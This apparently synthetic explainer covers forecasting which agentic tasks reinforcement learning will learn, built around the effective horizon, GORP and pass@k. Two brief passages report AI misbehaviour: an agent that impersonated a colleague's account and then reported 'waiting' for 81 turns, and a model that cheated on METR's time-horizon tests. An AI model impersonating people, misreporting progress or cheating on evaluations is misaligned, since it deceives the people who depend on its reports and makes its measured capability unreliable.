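# Predicting which long-horizon agentic tasks reinforcement learning will learn next

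## What does it mean to predict that reinforcement learning will learn a task?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring actions. Engineers long used RL mainly for games and robots. AI companies now also use it to turn language models into agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by searching the web, running commands or editing files.

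*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) points out that the same reinforcement learning algorithms reach superhuman performance in some settings and learn nothing in others, and that the two kinds of setting can look similar in size and length. People usually find out which kind they have by running the training. The question here is whether they could know earlier, from something they can measure before training or soon after it starts.

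Laboratories could train models more efficiently if they knew in advance which tasks a model would learn. In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 2,048 mathematics problems and found that using only the 41% of problems that responded to training achieved the same accuracy in 3.6 times fewer steps. However, they had to complete the full training run to identify those problems. Predictions would also help labour policymakers anticipate which kinds of paid work agents will take on next. Epoch AI, a research institute, had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to a public OpenAI code repository. In a small but growing share of cases, the changes one contributor made in a single day would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours, by these estimates. Governments and companies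 would also want to know before a training run, rather than after it, if an agent is about to become good at breaking into computer networks.

### A repair agent as the running example

An agent might be asked to fix a bug in a software project. It receives a bug report and a copy of the project, and it can read files, edit them and run commands. When it declares the work finished, a program runs tests the agent has never seen. In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 4,574 tasks of this kind, built from real bug reports. The model's only tool was a command line, and each attempt could last at most 100 turns.

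The *environment* is the setting the agent acts in: the project, the tools, the bug report and the test program. It covers what the agent observes, what its actions change and how it earns reward. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. Here the language model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every command it might write next, given what it has seen so far. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, which for software repair *FC-SWE* (2026) defines as running from the project's original state to the verdict on the submitted change. (Much of the literature says "episode" or "trajectory" instead.)

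The *reward* in this example is 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they do not. Researchers call it verifiable because an automatic check computes it, and sparse because it comes only at the end. A dense reward would also give credit for partial progress, for example for each test that starts to pass. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, allows for both sparse and dense rewards in its general description of agent training.

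Some actions in a rollout affect the outcome more than others, and *Q-values* measure this difference. Suppose an agent has spent eleven actions reading and can now either open the file named in the error message or start rewriting an unrelated module. We restart it many times from this point and let it follow its policy after either action. If 40% of continuations end in a working repair after it opens the file, compared with 10% after it starts the rewrite, the Q-values of the two actions are 0.4 and 0.1. These values hold only for this policy, because a more skilled agent might recover from the pointless rewrite, which would shrink the gap.

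*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this thought experiment into a training method. The system chooses up to four decision points in an attempt, restores the project to its state at each one, tries a different action and continues to the end. The difference in outcome becomes the score of the original action. A single replay gives a crude estimate, because the difference can only be 1, 0 or −1, but the method still helped. After equal training time on the same hardware, the agent solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repair problems, against 36.7% for an agent trained only on final outcomes.

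*Sample complexity* is the amount of interaction an algorithm needs to reach a stated level of performance. Laidlaw and colleagues define it strictly, as the number of actions after which the algorithm has at least an even chance of having found the best possible policy. They prove that if exactly one sequence of actions earns any reward, an algorithm may have to try about half of all sequences. With three choices at each of 50 steps, that is roughly 3.6 × 10^23 attempts. Li and colleagues also capped attempts at 50 actions, with far more than three choices at every step, but their main training runs used only 24,000 attempts. For so few attempts to be enough, either the tasks must have some structure that makes good actions stand out early, or the language model must avoid nearly all the useless sequences from the start. Much of the forecasting problem is measuring how far each of these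 holds for a given task.

### How the training works, and what a pass rate measures

Such agents are usually trained by comparing several attempts at the same task. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm of this type, the current model makes several independent attempts, eight in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, and the test program scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score, often rescales the result, and then adjusts the model to make the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If two of the eight repairs pass, the average is 0.25, so the successes count as +0.75 and the failures as −0.25 before any rescaling. Every action in an attempt gets the same number, including the pointless ones in a successful repair. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every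 difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round.

The *pass rate* is the share of single attempts that succeed, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists pass@k among the main measures for code-writing models. For one task with pass rate p and independent attempts, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds 11% of the time therefore has about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

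The formula gives misleading results when applied to an average over many tasks. An agent that always solves 11 tasks in 100 and never solves the other 89 also has an average pass rate of 0.11, but its pass@8 is still 0.11, and no task gives the training algorithm a mixture of successes and failures to compare. An agent with an 11% chance on every task would produce such a mixture on about three tasks in five, given eight attempts at each. Forecasting from an average pass rate therefore requires knowing how pass rates vary across tasks.

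When the sample is small, inserting an observed pass rate into the formula gives values that are consistently too low, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). A better estimate takes n attempts, of which c succeeded, and calculates the probability that a random draw of k of them includes at least one success. This probability is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 16 attempts and k = 8, this estimate is 0.77, while the simple formula gives 0.66.

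### Three quantities called "horizon"

Researchers who call a task long-horizon may mean any of three quantities. *Episode length*, written T, is the number of actions in one attempt. The *time horizon*, as the evaluation group METR defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task, in hours of expert human work, at which a model is expected to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. The *effective horizon*, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced, is roughly the number of steps one has to look ahead before random play reveals the best action. The next section defines it exactly.

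Episode length can be a poor guide to how long a task would take a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where some code was stored, download it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The attempt took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but only two actions changed anything outside the agent. A person would probably have asked the right colleague and finished quickly, even though the task was long when measured by episode length.

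METR observes that agents typically take fewer actions than people do, often because they write a piece of code in one go, so a task that takes a person two hours can be a fairly short episode for an agent. METR also does not treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a 1,000-hour task, however many actions an agent would need to finish them, because a thousand people could split the work.

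Tasks with the same episode length and human completion time can have different effective horizons. For example, two environments might contain the same software fault, which takes an engineer two hours to fix, and limit the agent to 50 actions. The first gives a small reward for each of ten tests that the agent gets to pass, while the second gives a reward only when all ten pass. In the first, a good edit leads to more reward on average than a bad one even if the agent plays clumsily afterwards, so the good edit is apparent almost at once. In the second, clumsy play gets no reward after either edit, so telling them apart requires looking much further ahead. In most of the 155 environments that Laidlaw and colleagues analysed, mainly video games and grid puzzles, the effective horizon was far shorter than the episode.

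Human time is the easiest of these quantities to explain to an outsider, but on its own it poorly separates the tasks a model can do from those it can't. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What a forecast has to fix

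A prediction that reinforcement learning will learn a task needs to be specific enough to turn out false. "Agents will soon learn to repair software" is too vague. A testable version is that, by 1 July 2027, 60 training steps with eight attempts per task will bring the open model gpt-oss-20b, with a command line as its only tool, to an average pass rate of at least 40% on a named set of unseen repair tasks. This specifies the task, the starting model, the training budget, the success threshold and the date. If any of these were left open, the prediction could be judged true or false depending on how that detail was filled in.

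The description of the task has to include the rule for counting success. When METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some of the tests. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

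The problems that training improves depend heavily on the starting model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared eighteen training runs built on two small language models. Runs by different groups on the same model largely agreed on which hard mathematics problems improved, but the improvements correlated at only 0.25 between the two models. These were competition problems rather than hundred-turn repairs, but long tasks probably depend on the starting model at least as much. The specification should also include the surrounding software, which *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls the harness (the loop that runs the tools, stores notes and retries failed steps). The paper reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

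Zhou and colleagues define *learnability*, meaning how much a task's pass rate rises under training, relative to a model, an algorithm, a reward, a body of training data and an amount of training. A task whose pass rate stays flat for 60 steps might rise after 600.

A success threshold is hard to specify because whether it is met depends on when success is measured and on which tasks. In the software experiment by Luo and colleagues, the success rate rose from about 0.11 to about 0.43 over 60 steps, after peaking near 0.6. A forecast of "at least 50%" would have been true in the middle of training but false at the end. Their curve also tracks reward during training, whereas Li and colleagues tested their agent on tasks kept out of the training set, which is a harder standard and, for most purposes, the relevant one.

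A forecast without a date is a conditional claim about what will happen if somebody trains a particular model in a particular way. A forecaster who adds a date is also predicting that somebody will build the environment and pay for the run by then.

### Learnable, already done, and good enough to use

A high score after training does not show that the training taught anything. Luo and colleagues also trained their model on everyday office and shopping tasks, with the same algorithm and settings, and its success rate rose from about 0.48 to about 0.55. A prediction of "above 40% after training" would have been correct for both repairs and everyday tasks, but on the everyday tasks it was already true before training. Zhou and colleagues separate current ability from learning by calling the current pass rate *solvability*, and they label tasks that start near the ceiling and stay there "mastered".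 The distinction affects how good a forecasting method looks. Signals that Duan could compute before training accounted for 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy on the two models, but only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in improvement. Final accuracy is easier to predict than improvement, so a forecaster who reports success only at predicting final accuracy has shown little about their ability to predict improvement.

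A change that passes automatic tests may still not be good enough for a project to use. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a software project, to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. This estimate adjusts for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a comparison set of human-written changes that their projects had in fact adopted. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR does not read the result as a fundamental limit on what they can do, because they had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer would. Passing the tests and being usable by the project are therefore separate outcomes to forecast. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around the maintainer's decision,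 which grades changes for quality as well as correctness.

Consistency also matters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability, which includes giving the same result on repeated attempts and coping with small changes in the setting, had improved much less than accuracy. One of the main researchers behind METR's time-horizon work estimates that certain tasks, where errors are costly and hard to spot, are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more (METR, 2026). Current test suites can barely measure performance at that level. The same researcher estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length.

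## How can random play show that an environment is easy to learn?

A program that picks its actions at random plays most games badly, but its scores can show which opening move is better. If random play earns more on average after one move than after the alternatives, that is a reason to choose that move. Laidlaw and colleagues built their theory of the effective horizon on this idea. The theory covers environments with A available actions and T steps per attempt, in which every attempt starts from the same state and the same actions always have the same results. A solution is therefore one of A^T possible lists of T actions.

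### The worst case

In the worst case, already mentioned, only one list of actions earns any reward, here 1. As with a combination lock, nothing indicates that the first few choices were right. Theorem 2.1 of the paper gives the sample complexity of this case almost exactly. Some algorithm solves any environment of this size within T⌈A^T/2⌉ actions, where the brackets mean rounding up. Conversely, for every algorithm, some environment of this size requires at least T(⌈A^T/2⌉ − 1) actions. The two limits differ by T actions, or one attempt.

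The algorithm behind the upper limit shuffles all the lists of actions, tries half of them and returns the best, so it has at least an even chance of trying an optimal one. For the lower limit, consider A^T locks that differ only in their combination. A failed attempt earns zero and rules out only one combination, so an algorithm that has tried fewer than about half of the lists cannot have an even chance of opening each of the locks. With two actions and 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 lists and the limit is about 10.5 million actions. Each further step doubles the number of lists.

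### A deliberately simple algorithm

In most environments, an attempt shows more than whether the whole list of actions was right. Laidlaw and colleagues measure how much more with an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It has two settings, a lookahead k and a number of rollouts m, and it chooses the T actions one at a time, starting with the first.

To choose the action for step i, GORP replays the i − 1 actions it has already chosen, which brings it back to the same state. From there it tries all A^k possible sequences of the next k actions. It tries each sequence m times, acting at random afterwards until the attempt ends. The sequence's score is the average reward from step i onwards over those m attempts. GORP keeps only the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, then repeats the process for step i + 1.

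With k = 1, GORP tries each action many times, playing on at random after it, and keeps the action that did best on average. With two actions, 20 steps and 100 rollouts per action, this takes 200 rollouts per step, or 4,000 rollouts and 80,000 actions in total. When k is larger, GORP keeps only the first action of the best sequence, because at the next step it can judge the later ones again with an exhaustive search that reaches one step further.

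GORP always finishes its attempts at random, even at step 15, after fourteen good choices. Practical algorithms instead collect new attempts with a policy that earlier attempts have changed, so exploration and learning affect each other and are hard to analyse together. GORP is easier to analyse because every score is a plain average of independent samples, which standard statistical tools can handle. Replaying a list of actions works only in deterministic environments, but *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to environments with randomness.

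### How far ahead GORP has to look

If m were so large that the averages were exact, GORP's success would depend only on k. Let Q^1(s, a) be the Q-value of action a in state s under the random policy. The values for deeper lookahead follow from it by repeating one calculation:

Q^(i+1)(s, a) = R(s, a) + max over a′ of Q^i(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the state that the action leads to. Q^2 is the reward expected from taking action a, then the next action with the highest Q^1, and then acting at random. Each step of Q-value iteration (QVI) replaces one more random action with a chosen one. Laidlaw and colleagues call an environment *k-QVI-solvable* if an agent that always takes an action with the highest Q^k earns the largest possible total reward, however it breaks ties. GORP with lookahead k estimates Q^k.

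Every environment is T-QVI-solvable, because no random actions remain at k = T. The useful cases have a small k, and about two-thirds of the paper's 155 environments are solvable with k = 1. In those environments, an agent that knew only the average results of random play could play perfectly.

### The effective horizon

A small k does not help much if GORP needs a billion rollouts to see the difference between two actions. The definition of the effective horizon therefore counts both. For each k, let m_k be the smallest number of rollouts that gives GORP at least an even chance of returning an optimal list, or infinity if no number is enough. Then

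H_k = k + log_A(m_k)

and the effective horizon H is the smallest H_k over all k from 1 to T. The logarithm converts rollouts into steps of lookahead. With two actions, multiplying the rollouts by eight costs as much as looking three steps further ahead, because each extra step doubles the number of sequences to try.

GORP settles T actions. For each one, it tries A^k sequences, makes m attempts per sequence and takes T steps per attempt, including the steps spent replaying settled actions. The total is T × A^k × m × T, or T²A^k m steps. Since m equals A^(log_A m), this is T²A^(k + log_A m), which becomes T²A^H with the best choice of k and m. The worst-case number of steps grows exponentially with the episode length T, whereas this total grows exponentially with H and only quadratically with T. GORP therefore needs far fewer steps to solve a 100-step environment with an effective horizon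 of 5 than to solve a 30-step lock.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always avoid the factor A^H. Their example is a chain of short locks, each H steps long and each giving a reward of 1 when it opens. With two actions, 20 steps and locks of length 5, no algorithm can guarantee a 50% chance of success on every such chain in fewer than 1,200 actions. GORP needs at most 12,800, so it is inefficient, but no algorithm can avoid the exponential factor on these chains.

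### Estimating H from the gap between actions

The definition does not explain how to calculate H without running GORP. Theorem 5.4 gives an upper limit for environments that are k-QVI-solvable and have no negative rewards:

H_k ≤ k + max log_A( Q^k(s, a) × V*(s) / Δ^k(s)² ) + log_A( 6 ln(2TA^k) )

The first term, k, is the price of exhaustive lookahead.

The middle term measures how many rollouts GORP needs to tell the best action from the others. The gap Δ^k(s) is the difference in Q^k between the best action in state s and the best action with a lower Q^k. It is squared because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so if the gap halves and nothing else changes, GORP needs four times as many rollouts. The numerator bounds the variance of the reward across rollouts. V*(s) is the most that perfect play could still earn from state s, so every rollout's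 reward lies between 0 and V*(s), and a reward in that range with average Q has a variance of at most Q × V*. The maximum is over all actions in every state that optimal play can reach, so one state with a very small gap, even late in the task, can raise the bound for the whole environment.

The last term accounts for the number of chances for error. GORP compares up to A^k sequences at each of T steps, and the proof requires all T choices to be right with a probability of at least one half. The term grows very slowly. With two actions, 20 steps and k = 1, it is about 4.7.

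For the 20-step lock, the right first action leads to the reward only if the next 19 random choices are all right. Its value under random play is therefore 1/2^19, and since the wrong action has a value of 0, the gap is also 1/2^19. V* is 1, so the fraction in the middle term is 2^19, which makes the term 19, and adding k = 1 gives 20. The lock is 1-QVI-solvable, so random play does point to the right action, but only about once in half a million rollouts. The effective horizon is close to the full length of the task. GORP would need a few hundred million actions, while trying action lists in random order would take about 10 million. GORP needs more because it repeats its search at every step.

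### A long delay does not by itself make a task hard

Now suppose the 20-step environment pays 1 for each correct action until the first mistake. Under random play, the right first action is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which is almost exactly 2, and the wrong one is worth 0. The gap is 2 and perfect play earns 20, so the fraction is 2 × 20 / 2² = 10. Leaving out the last term, the limit on H is 1 + log₂(10), or about 4.3.

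The true value of H is even lower. A correct action always earns at least 1 and a wrong action always earns 0, so one rollout of each is enough to tell them apart. Therefore m_1 = 1 and H = 1, and GORP solves the environment in 800 actions. The theorem overestimates H because its proof allows for wrong actions that sometimes earn high rewards, which never happens here.

What happens if the environment withholds all of this reward until the end? The agent now sees nothing for 20 steps and then receives one number, the count of correct actions before its first mistake. The right first action is still worth about 2 under random play and the wrong one 0. Later in the attempt the comparison is just as clear. After nine correct actions, a wrong tenth action always leads to a final score of 9, and a correct one to at least 10. One rollout of each action is still enough, so H is still 1. (The limit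 from the theorem does rise, to about 9.6 before its last term, because the formula treats points that the agent has already secured as if they could vary.)

Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with an older measure of difficulty, the effective planning window, which is the number of steps ahead an agent must search if it ignores all later reward. The window is one step when the environment gives its reward immediately, but all 20 steps when the reward comes at the end, which makes the predicted difficulty as high as for the lock. Random rollouts avoid this problem because they run to the end of the attempt and so capture the delayed reward, if only crudely.

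The same holds for the repair agent of the previous section if it earns credit for each of ten tests. As long as the total is the same, GORP is unaffected by whether the credit arrives when a test starts to pass or after the last action. The timing doesn't affect GRPO either, because it scores only whole attempts.

Noise from later actions can obscure the right action even when its reward arrives immediately. Suppose each of the 20 steps gives a reward of 1 for a correct action, regardless of earlier mistakes. Under random play, the right first action then has an expected total reward of 10.5, and the wrong one 9.5. But the total from the other 19 steps varies between rollouts, typically by about two points above or below its average. If GORP made one rollout of each action and broke ties at random, it would pick the right one only about 63% of the time. The theorem's limit, without its last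 term, rises to about 8.7, although an agent that looked only at the next reward would never make a mistake. Delay therefore matters insofar as it lets later actions obscure the effect of a good first move. In the 20-step lock they obscure it almost completely, because the other 19 choices must all be right before the first one shows any benefit.

### When random play favours the wrong action

More rollouts can always overcome noise, but they cannot help if the average return under random play is higher for the worse action. Consider an environment with two actions and three steps. A safe first action gives an immediate reward of 0.4 and nothing more. The better first action leads to a reward of 1, but only if the next two choices are both right. Random play gets both right a quarter of the time, so the better action has an average return of 0.25 under random play, and GORP with k = 1 chooses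 the safe one.

Extra rollouts make this worse. With two rollouts per action, GORP still picks the better branch 44% of the time, because a single success raises that branch's average to 0.5. With a thousand rollouts, the averages are accurate and GORP almost never picks it. No number of rollouts gives GORP a 50% chance of picking the better branch, so H_1 is infinite.

Looking ahead one more step fixes this. With k = 2, GORP tries the better first action followed by each possible second action. The right second action leaves only one random action, so this sequence is worth 0.5, which beats 0.4. A single rollout per sequence is enough to give a 50% chance of choosing correctly, and at the next step the lookahead covers all the remaining actions. The effective horizon is therefore 2.

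The repair requires more search as the better branch gets longer. If the reward of 1 depended on ten further choices instead of two, the averages would favour the better branch only from k = 10 onwards, when a single random choice remains. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any number of steps and actions there is an environment where only complete lookahead makes the averages reliable. Their construction raises the safe reward to 0.75, which exceeds the better branch's average of at most 0.5 even when the agent searches all but the last step.

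Something similar could happen in software repair. A quick patch might make four of ten tests pass but leave the agent unable to make the rest pass. A proper repair would pass all ten, but only after two more correct edits. Giving credit for individual tests usually helps, but here it would lead an error-prone agent to favour the patch.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

This trap requires rewards of at least two different sizes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that it cannot arise if the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. As long as random play gives every action some chance, an action has a positive value under random play exactly when the goal is still reachable after it. Any action with a positive value is therefore correct, so every environment of this kind is 1-QVI-solvable.

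*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for a setting closer to language models. The model writes a solution to a mathematics problem piece by piece, each partial text can be reached by only one route, and a checker marks the finished answer right or wrong. In the paper's small demonstration, the agent writes three letters, each from A to D, and four of the 64 possible strings earn a reward: ACD, BDC, CAB and DBA. A letter's value is the chance of earning a reward if the remaining letters are picked at random. Each opening letter has a value of 1/16, because one of its 16 possible strings wins, so any of the four is a correct start. After an A, the letter C has a value of 1/4 and the other letters have a value of zero. Choosing the highest value at each step therefore always leads to a winning string, although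 the paper notes that it also tends to produce the same one every time.

What remains is the problem of the lock, that random play may almost never succeed. Let p be the smallest chance that random play reaches the goal after an action from which the goal is still reachable. Laidlaw and colleagues show that

H ≤ 1 + log_A( ln(2T) / p )

GORP needs only one successful rollout at each step. If it makes ln(2T)/p rollouts of a correct action, the chance that all of them fail is at most 1/(2T), so the total chance of failure over T steps is at most one half.

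One of their examples is a small grid in which an agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and has 100 steps to reach a green square. From the least favourable position, random play reaches it about once in 730 attempts. The formula gives an effective horizon of at most 8.5, and a more careful calculation brings it below 1.64. Random wandering often reaches the square because most detours can be undone, whereas it would almost never succeed if only one sequence of 100 moves worked.

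The same is true of a repair agent with a sparse reward, as long as its commands behave the same way each time. Random play would never rank a wrong action above a correct one. But random commands are so unlikely to fix a bug that H would be enormous. Only a policy that already prefers sensible commands, such as a pretrained language model, could make p large enough to be useful.

### From GORP to the algorithms people use

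There is reason to expect GORP's difficulties to resemble those of practical algorithms, even though nobody trains agents with it. GORP learns a separate action for every step and doesn't generalize between similar situations, as neural networks do. But policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, make an action more likely when high reward follows it. At the start of training from scratch, the policy is close to random, so the average reward that follows an action is close to its Q-value under random play. The first updates therefore push the policy towards the actions that GORP with k = 1 would choose.

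Laidlaw and colleagues make this precise with a simplified policy-gradient algorithm. It estimates the gradient for one step of the task from m attempts, puts all probability on the action with the largest estimate, and moves to the next step. For 1-QVI-solvable environments without negative rewards, its sample complexity is at most 2T²A^H̄, where H̄ is the upper limit from Theorem 5.4. They prove a comparable result for an algorithm that learns Q-values and works for k above 1. Both algorithms are much simpler than those used in practice, which update their choices at all steps at once and explore with a policy that keeps changing.

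*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) studies models that choose actions by how often those actions led to a goal in earlier attempts. The later actions in those attempts may have been much clumsier than the ones the model will take itself, an inconsistency the paper calls incoherence. In 140 environments with between 4 and 122 states, incoherence tended to be greater where the estimated effective horizon was longer. These environments are tiny, but the result fits the idea that common algorithms evaluate actions by what follows under unskilled play.

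If that is right, these algorithms should struggle in environments that look easy but have a long effective horizon. *The Effective Horizon Challenge*, by Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues, presents 43 such environments, with few states, short attempts, no randomness and extra rewards for partial progress. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, found an optimal policy in only 8 of them, and deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn Q-values with a neural network, did so in 12. Some of the other runs may have learned a good deal without meeting that strict standard, but short attempts and frequent rewards were clearly not enough to make the environments easy.

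An environment with a long effective horizon can still be easy for some algorithms. R-MAX, an older algorithm, records where each action leads and seeks out actions it has not tried. In an environment without randomness, it needs at most S × A × T actions, where S is the number of states. The small grid has 37 states, so the limit is 11,100 actions, however rarely random play finds the green square. GRPO keeps no such record, and for a repair agent the record would be far too large to fill in, because the states include every possible version of the project's code.

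## Does the effective horizon predict which environments are learned?

The formula T²A^H gives the number of steps GORP needs. To test whether it also predicts how PPO and DQN perform, Laidlaw and colleagues needed environments in which they could both calculate the effective horizon and run the training. The calculation requires a complete table of the reward and next state for every action in every state. Nobody knew how many states many popular video games had, so they wrote a program that tried every action in every state it could reach. They used it to build BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic environments with complete tables.

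Of these environments, 67 come from Atari games, 55 are levels of Procgen (a set of games with computer-generated levels) and 33 are grid puzzles from MiniGrid. They have 3 to 18 actions, last 10 to 200 steps, and have from a few dozen to tens of millions of states. Environments that look alike can have very different effective horizons. Two levels of the Procgen game Maze both have nine actions and 30 steps, but the calculated upper limit on the effective horizon is 1.3 for one and 14.2 for the other. With these limits, the formula gives roughly 16,000 steps for the first level and 3 × 10^16 for the second.

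They then trained PPO and DQN on every environment for up to five million steps, with five runs at each of two settings per algorithm. They counted an environment as solved if most runs with the better setting found an optimal policy, so a policy that reached 99% of the maximum reward counted as a failure. PPO solved 95 of the 155 environments and DQN solved 117.

### A yes-or-no test

The simplest predictor is whether an environment is 1-QVI-solvable, meaning that an agent can play perfectly by following random play's averages.

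| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Following random play's averages is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Following them is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments with the property and in 29% of those without it. Predicting success exactly where the property holds would be right in 116 cases, or 75%, compared with 61% for predicting success everywhere.

The test makes errors partly because it ignores how many rollouts it takes to see which action is better. The 20-step lock passes the test, but PPO would almost never open it. Some of the 24 failures probably have a similar cause. In the 15 environments where PPO succeeded without the property, a few steps of lookahead were enough to correct the averages.

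### The effective horizon against older measures

The effective horizon counts both lookahead and rollouts, so it should do better than the yes-or-no test. Laidlaw and colleagues compared T²A^H, using the tightest upper limit on H that they could calculate, with four older formulas for the number of training steps:

- The *worst-case* formula uses only the number of actions and the episode length.
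- The *covering length* is the number of random attempts that gives an even chance of having tried every action in every state.
- The *effective planning window*, described earlier, is how far ahead an agent must search if it ignores all later reward.
- The *strategic exploration* formula, S × A × T, is the limit for R-MAX, which seeks out actions it has not tried.

For PPO, the results were as follows.

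| Formula | Rank correlation | AUROC | Accuracy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.63 | factor of 72 billion |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.72 | factor of 6.3 million |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | factor of 110,000 |
| Strategic exploration | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.67 | factor of 20 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.86 | factor of 31 |

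The rank correlation measures how well the formula ranks environments by difficulty, counting only those that PPO solved (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the formula gives a lower number to a randomly chosen solved environment than to a randomly chosen unsolved one, so guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions when the forecaster predicts success if the formula's number is below some threshold and failure if it is above. The last column is the median factor by which the formula was too high or too low.

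The effective horizon was the best predictor on the first three measures. The strategic exploration formula came slightly closer in absolute terms, but it put environments in the wrong order almost as often as the right one because it describes a kind of exploration that PPO does not use. It also leaves out rewards, as do the worst-case formula and the covering length, even though a game with millions of states may be easy if the agent can earn the full reward without visiting most of them.

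The effective horizon's advantage is less clear for DQN. It still gave the best ranking, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.58 for the planning window. But it predicted whether DQN would succeed at all with an accuracy of 0.86, only slightly above the 0.85 reached by both the planning window and the covering length. Always predicting success would have scored 0.75.

The training times of PPO and DQN had a rank correlation of 0.77. The effective horizon therefore ranked environments for PPO about as well as an actual DQN run did, which is about as much as one could expect from a formula that includes nothing about neural networks.

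The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated, because the threshold is the one that worked best on the same 155 environments. A forecaster would have to take the threshold from earlier results with the same algorithm, since comparing the formula's output with the training budget can be misleading. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, the formula gives about 18 million steps, which is above the budget of five million, but PPO and DQN each solved it in under 1.5 million.

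The environments are also not fully independent, because BRIDGE includes the same game cut off at several lengths. Four games (Atlantis, Breakout, Freeway and Pong) account for 28 of the 67 Atari environments. A formula that fits Breakout can therefore be counted as correct up to eight times.

### Changing the reward or the starting policy

Laboratories often care more about whether a change to an environment will help than about how hard the environment is. Laidlaw and colleagues tested such changes using *reward shaping*, which adds rewards for partial progress. They gave each state of a MiniGrid puzzle a score, such as the number of open doors, the number of objects picked up or the agent's closeness to the goal. Each action earned an extra reward equal to the change in the score. An agent that opens a door and closes it again gains nothing overall, so the best policy stays the same. This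 produced 77 new versions of the 33 puzzles.

For PPO, the correlation between predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 using the effective horizon and 0.20 using the planning window. For DQN, the planning window predicted better, with a correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.35 for the effective horizon. The paper concludes that the effective horizon does well for both algorithms, but these correlations support that only for PPO, and only moderately.

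The effective horizon predicted the sizes of the changes less well. It was typically wrong by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. The formulas that ignore rewards always predict that shaping will change nothing, and they were typically wrong by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9, because shaping usually had a small effect. The comparison also covers only puzzles that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping, so it excludes the cases of most interest to a forecaster, in which the algorithm can solve a puzzle only with shaping.

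The second test replaced the random starting policy with a pretrained one in 82 environments. For Atari games, the pretrained policy imitated recordings of human players. For Procgen, it came from training on 500 other levels. The theory accounts for the change by finishing GORP's rollouts with the pretrained policy instead of random play. Its predicted changes in PPO's training time had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes. Predictions from the covering length, the only other formula that depends on the starting policy, had a correlation of −0.36. But the effective horizon's predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.7, again worse than predicting no change, which was typically off by a factor of 2.2. The effective horizon gives some indication of which environments will benefit most from a better starting policy, but little indication of how large the benefit will be.

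Partial credit can matter much more for language-model agents than it did for these puzzles. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides long attempts at milestones and rewards progress between them. Its success rate on the long tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent controls through text, was 92.9%, compared with 53.5% for GRPO. The method also changes how the algorithm compares attempts, so the reward alone may not explain the gain. The gain fits the theory, but nobody had predicted its size from rollouts.

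### Environments with randomness

GORP works only in deterministic environments. For environments with randomness, Laidlaw and colleagues introduce shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning (SQIRL) in their second paper. This algorithm replaces GORP's averages with a neural network.

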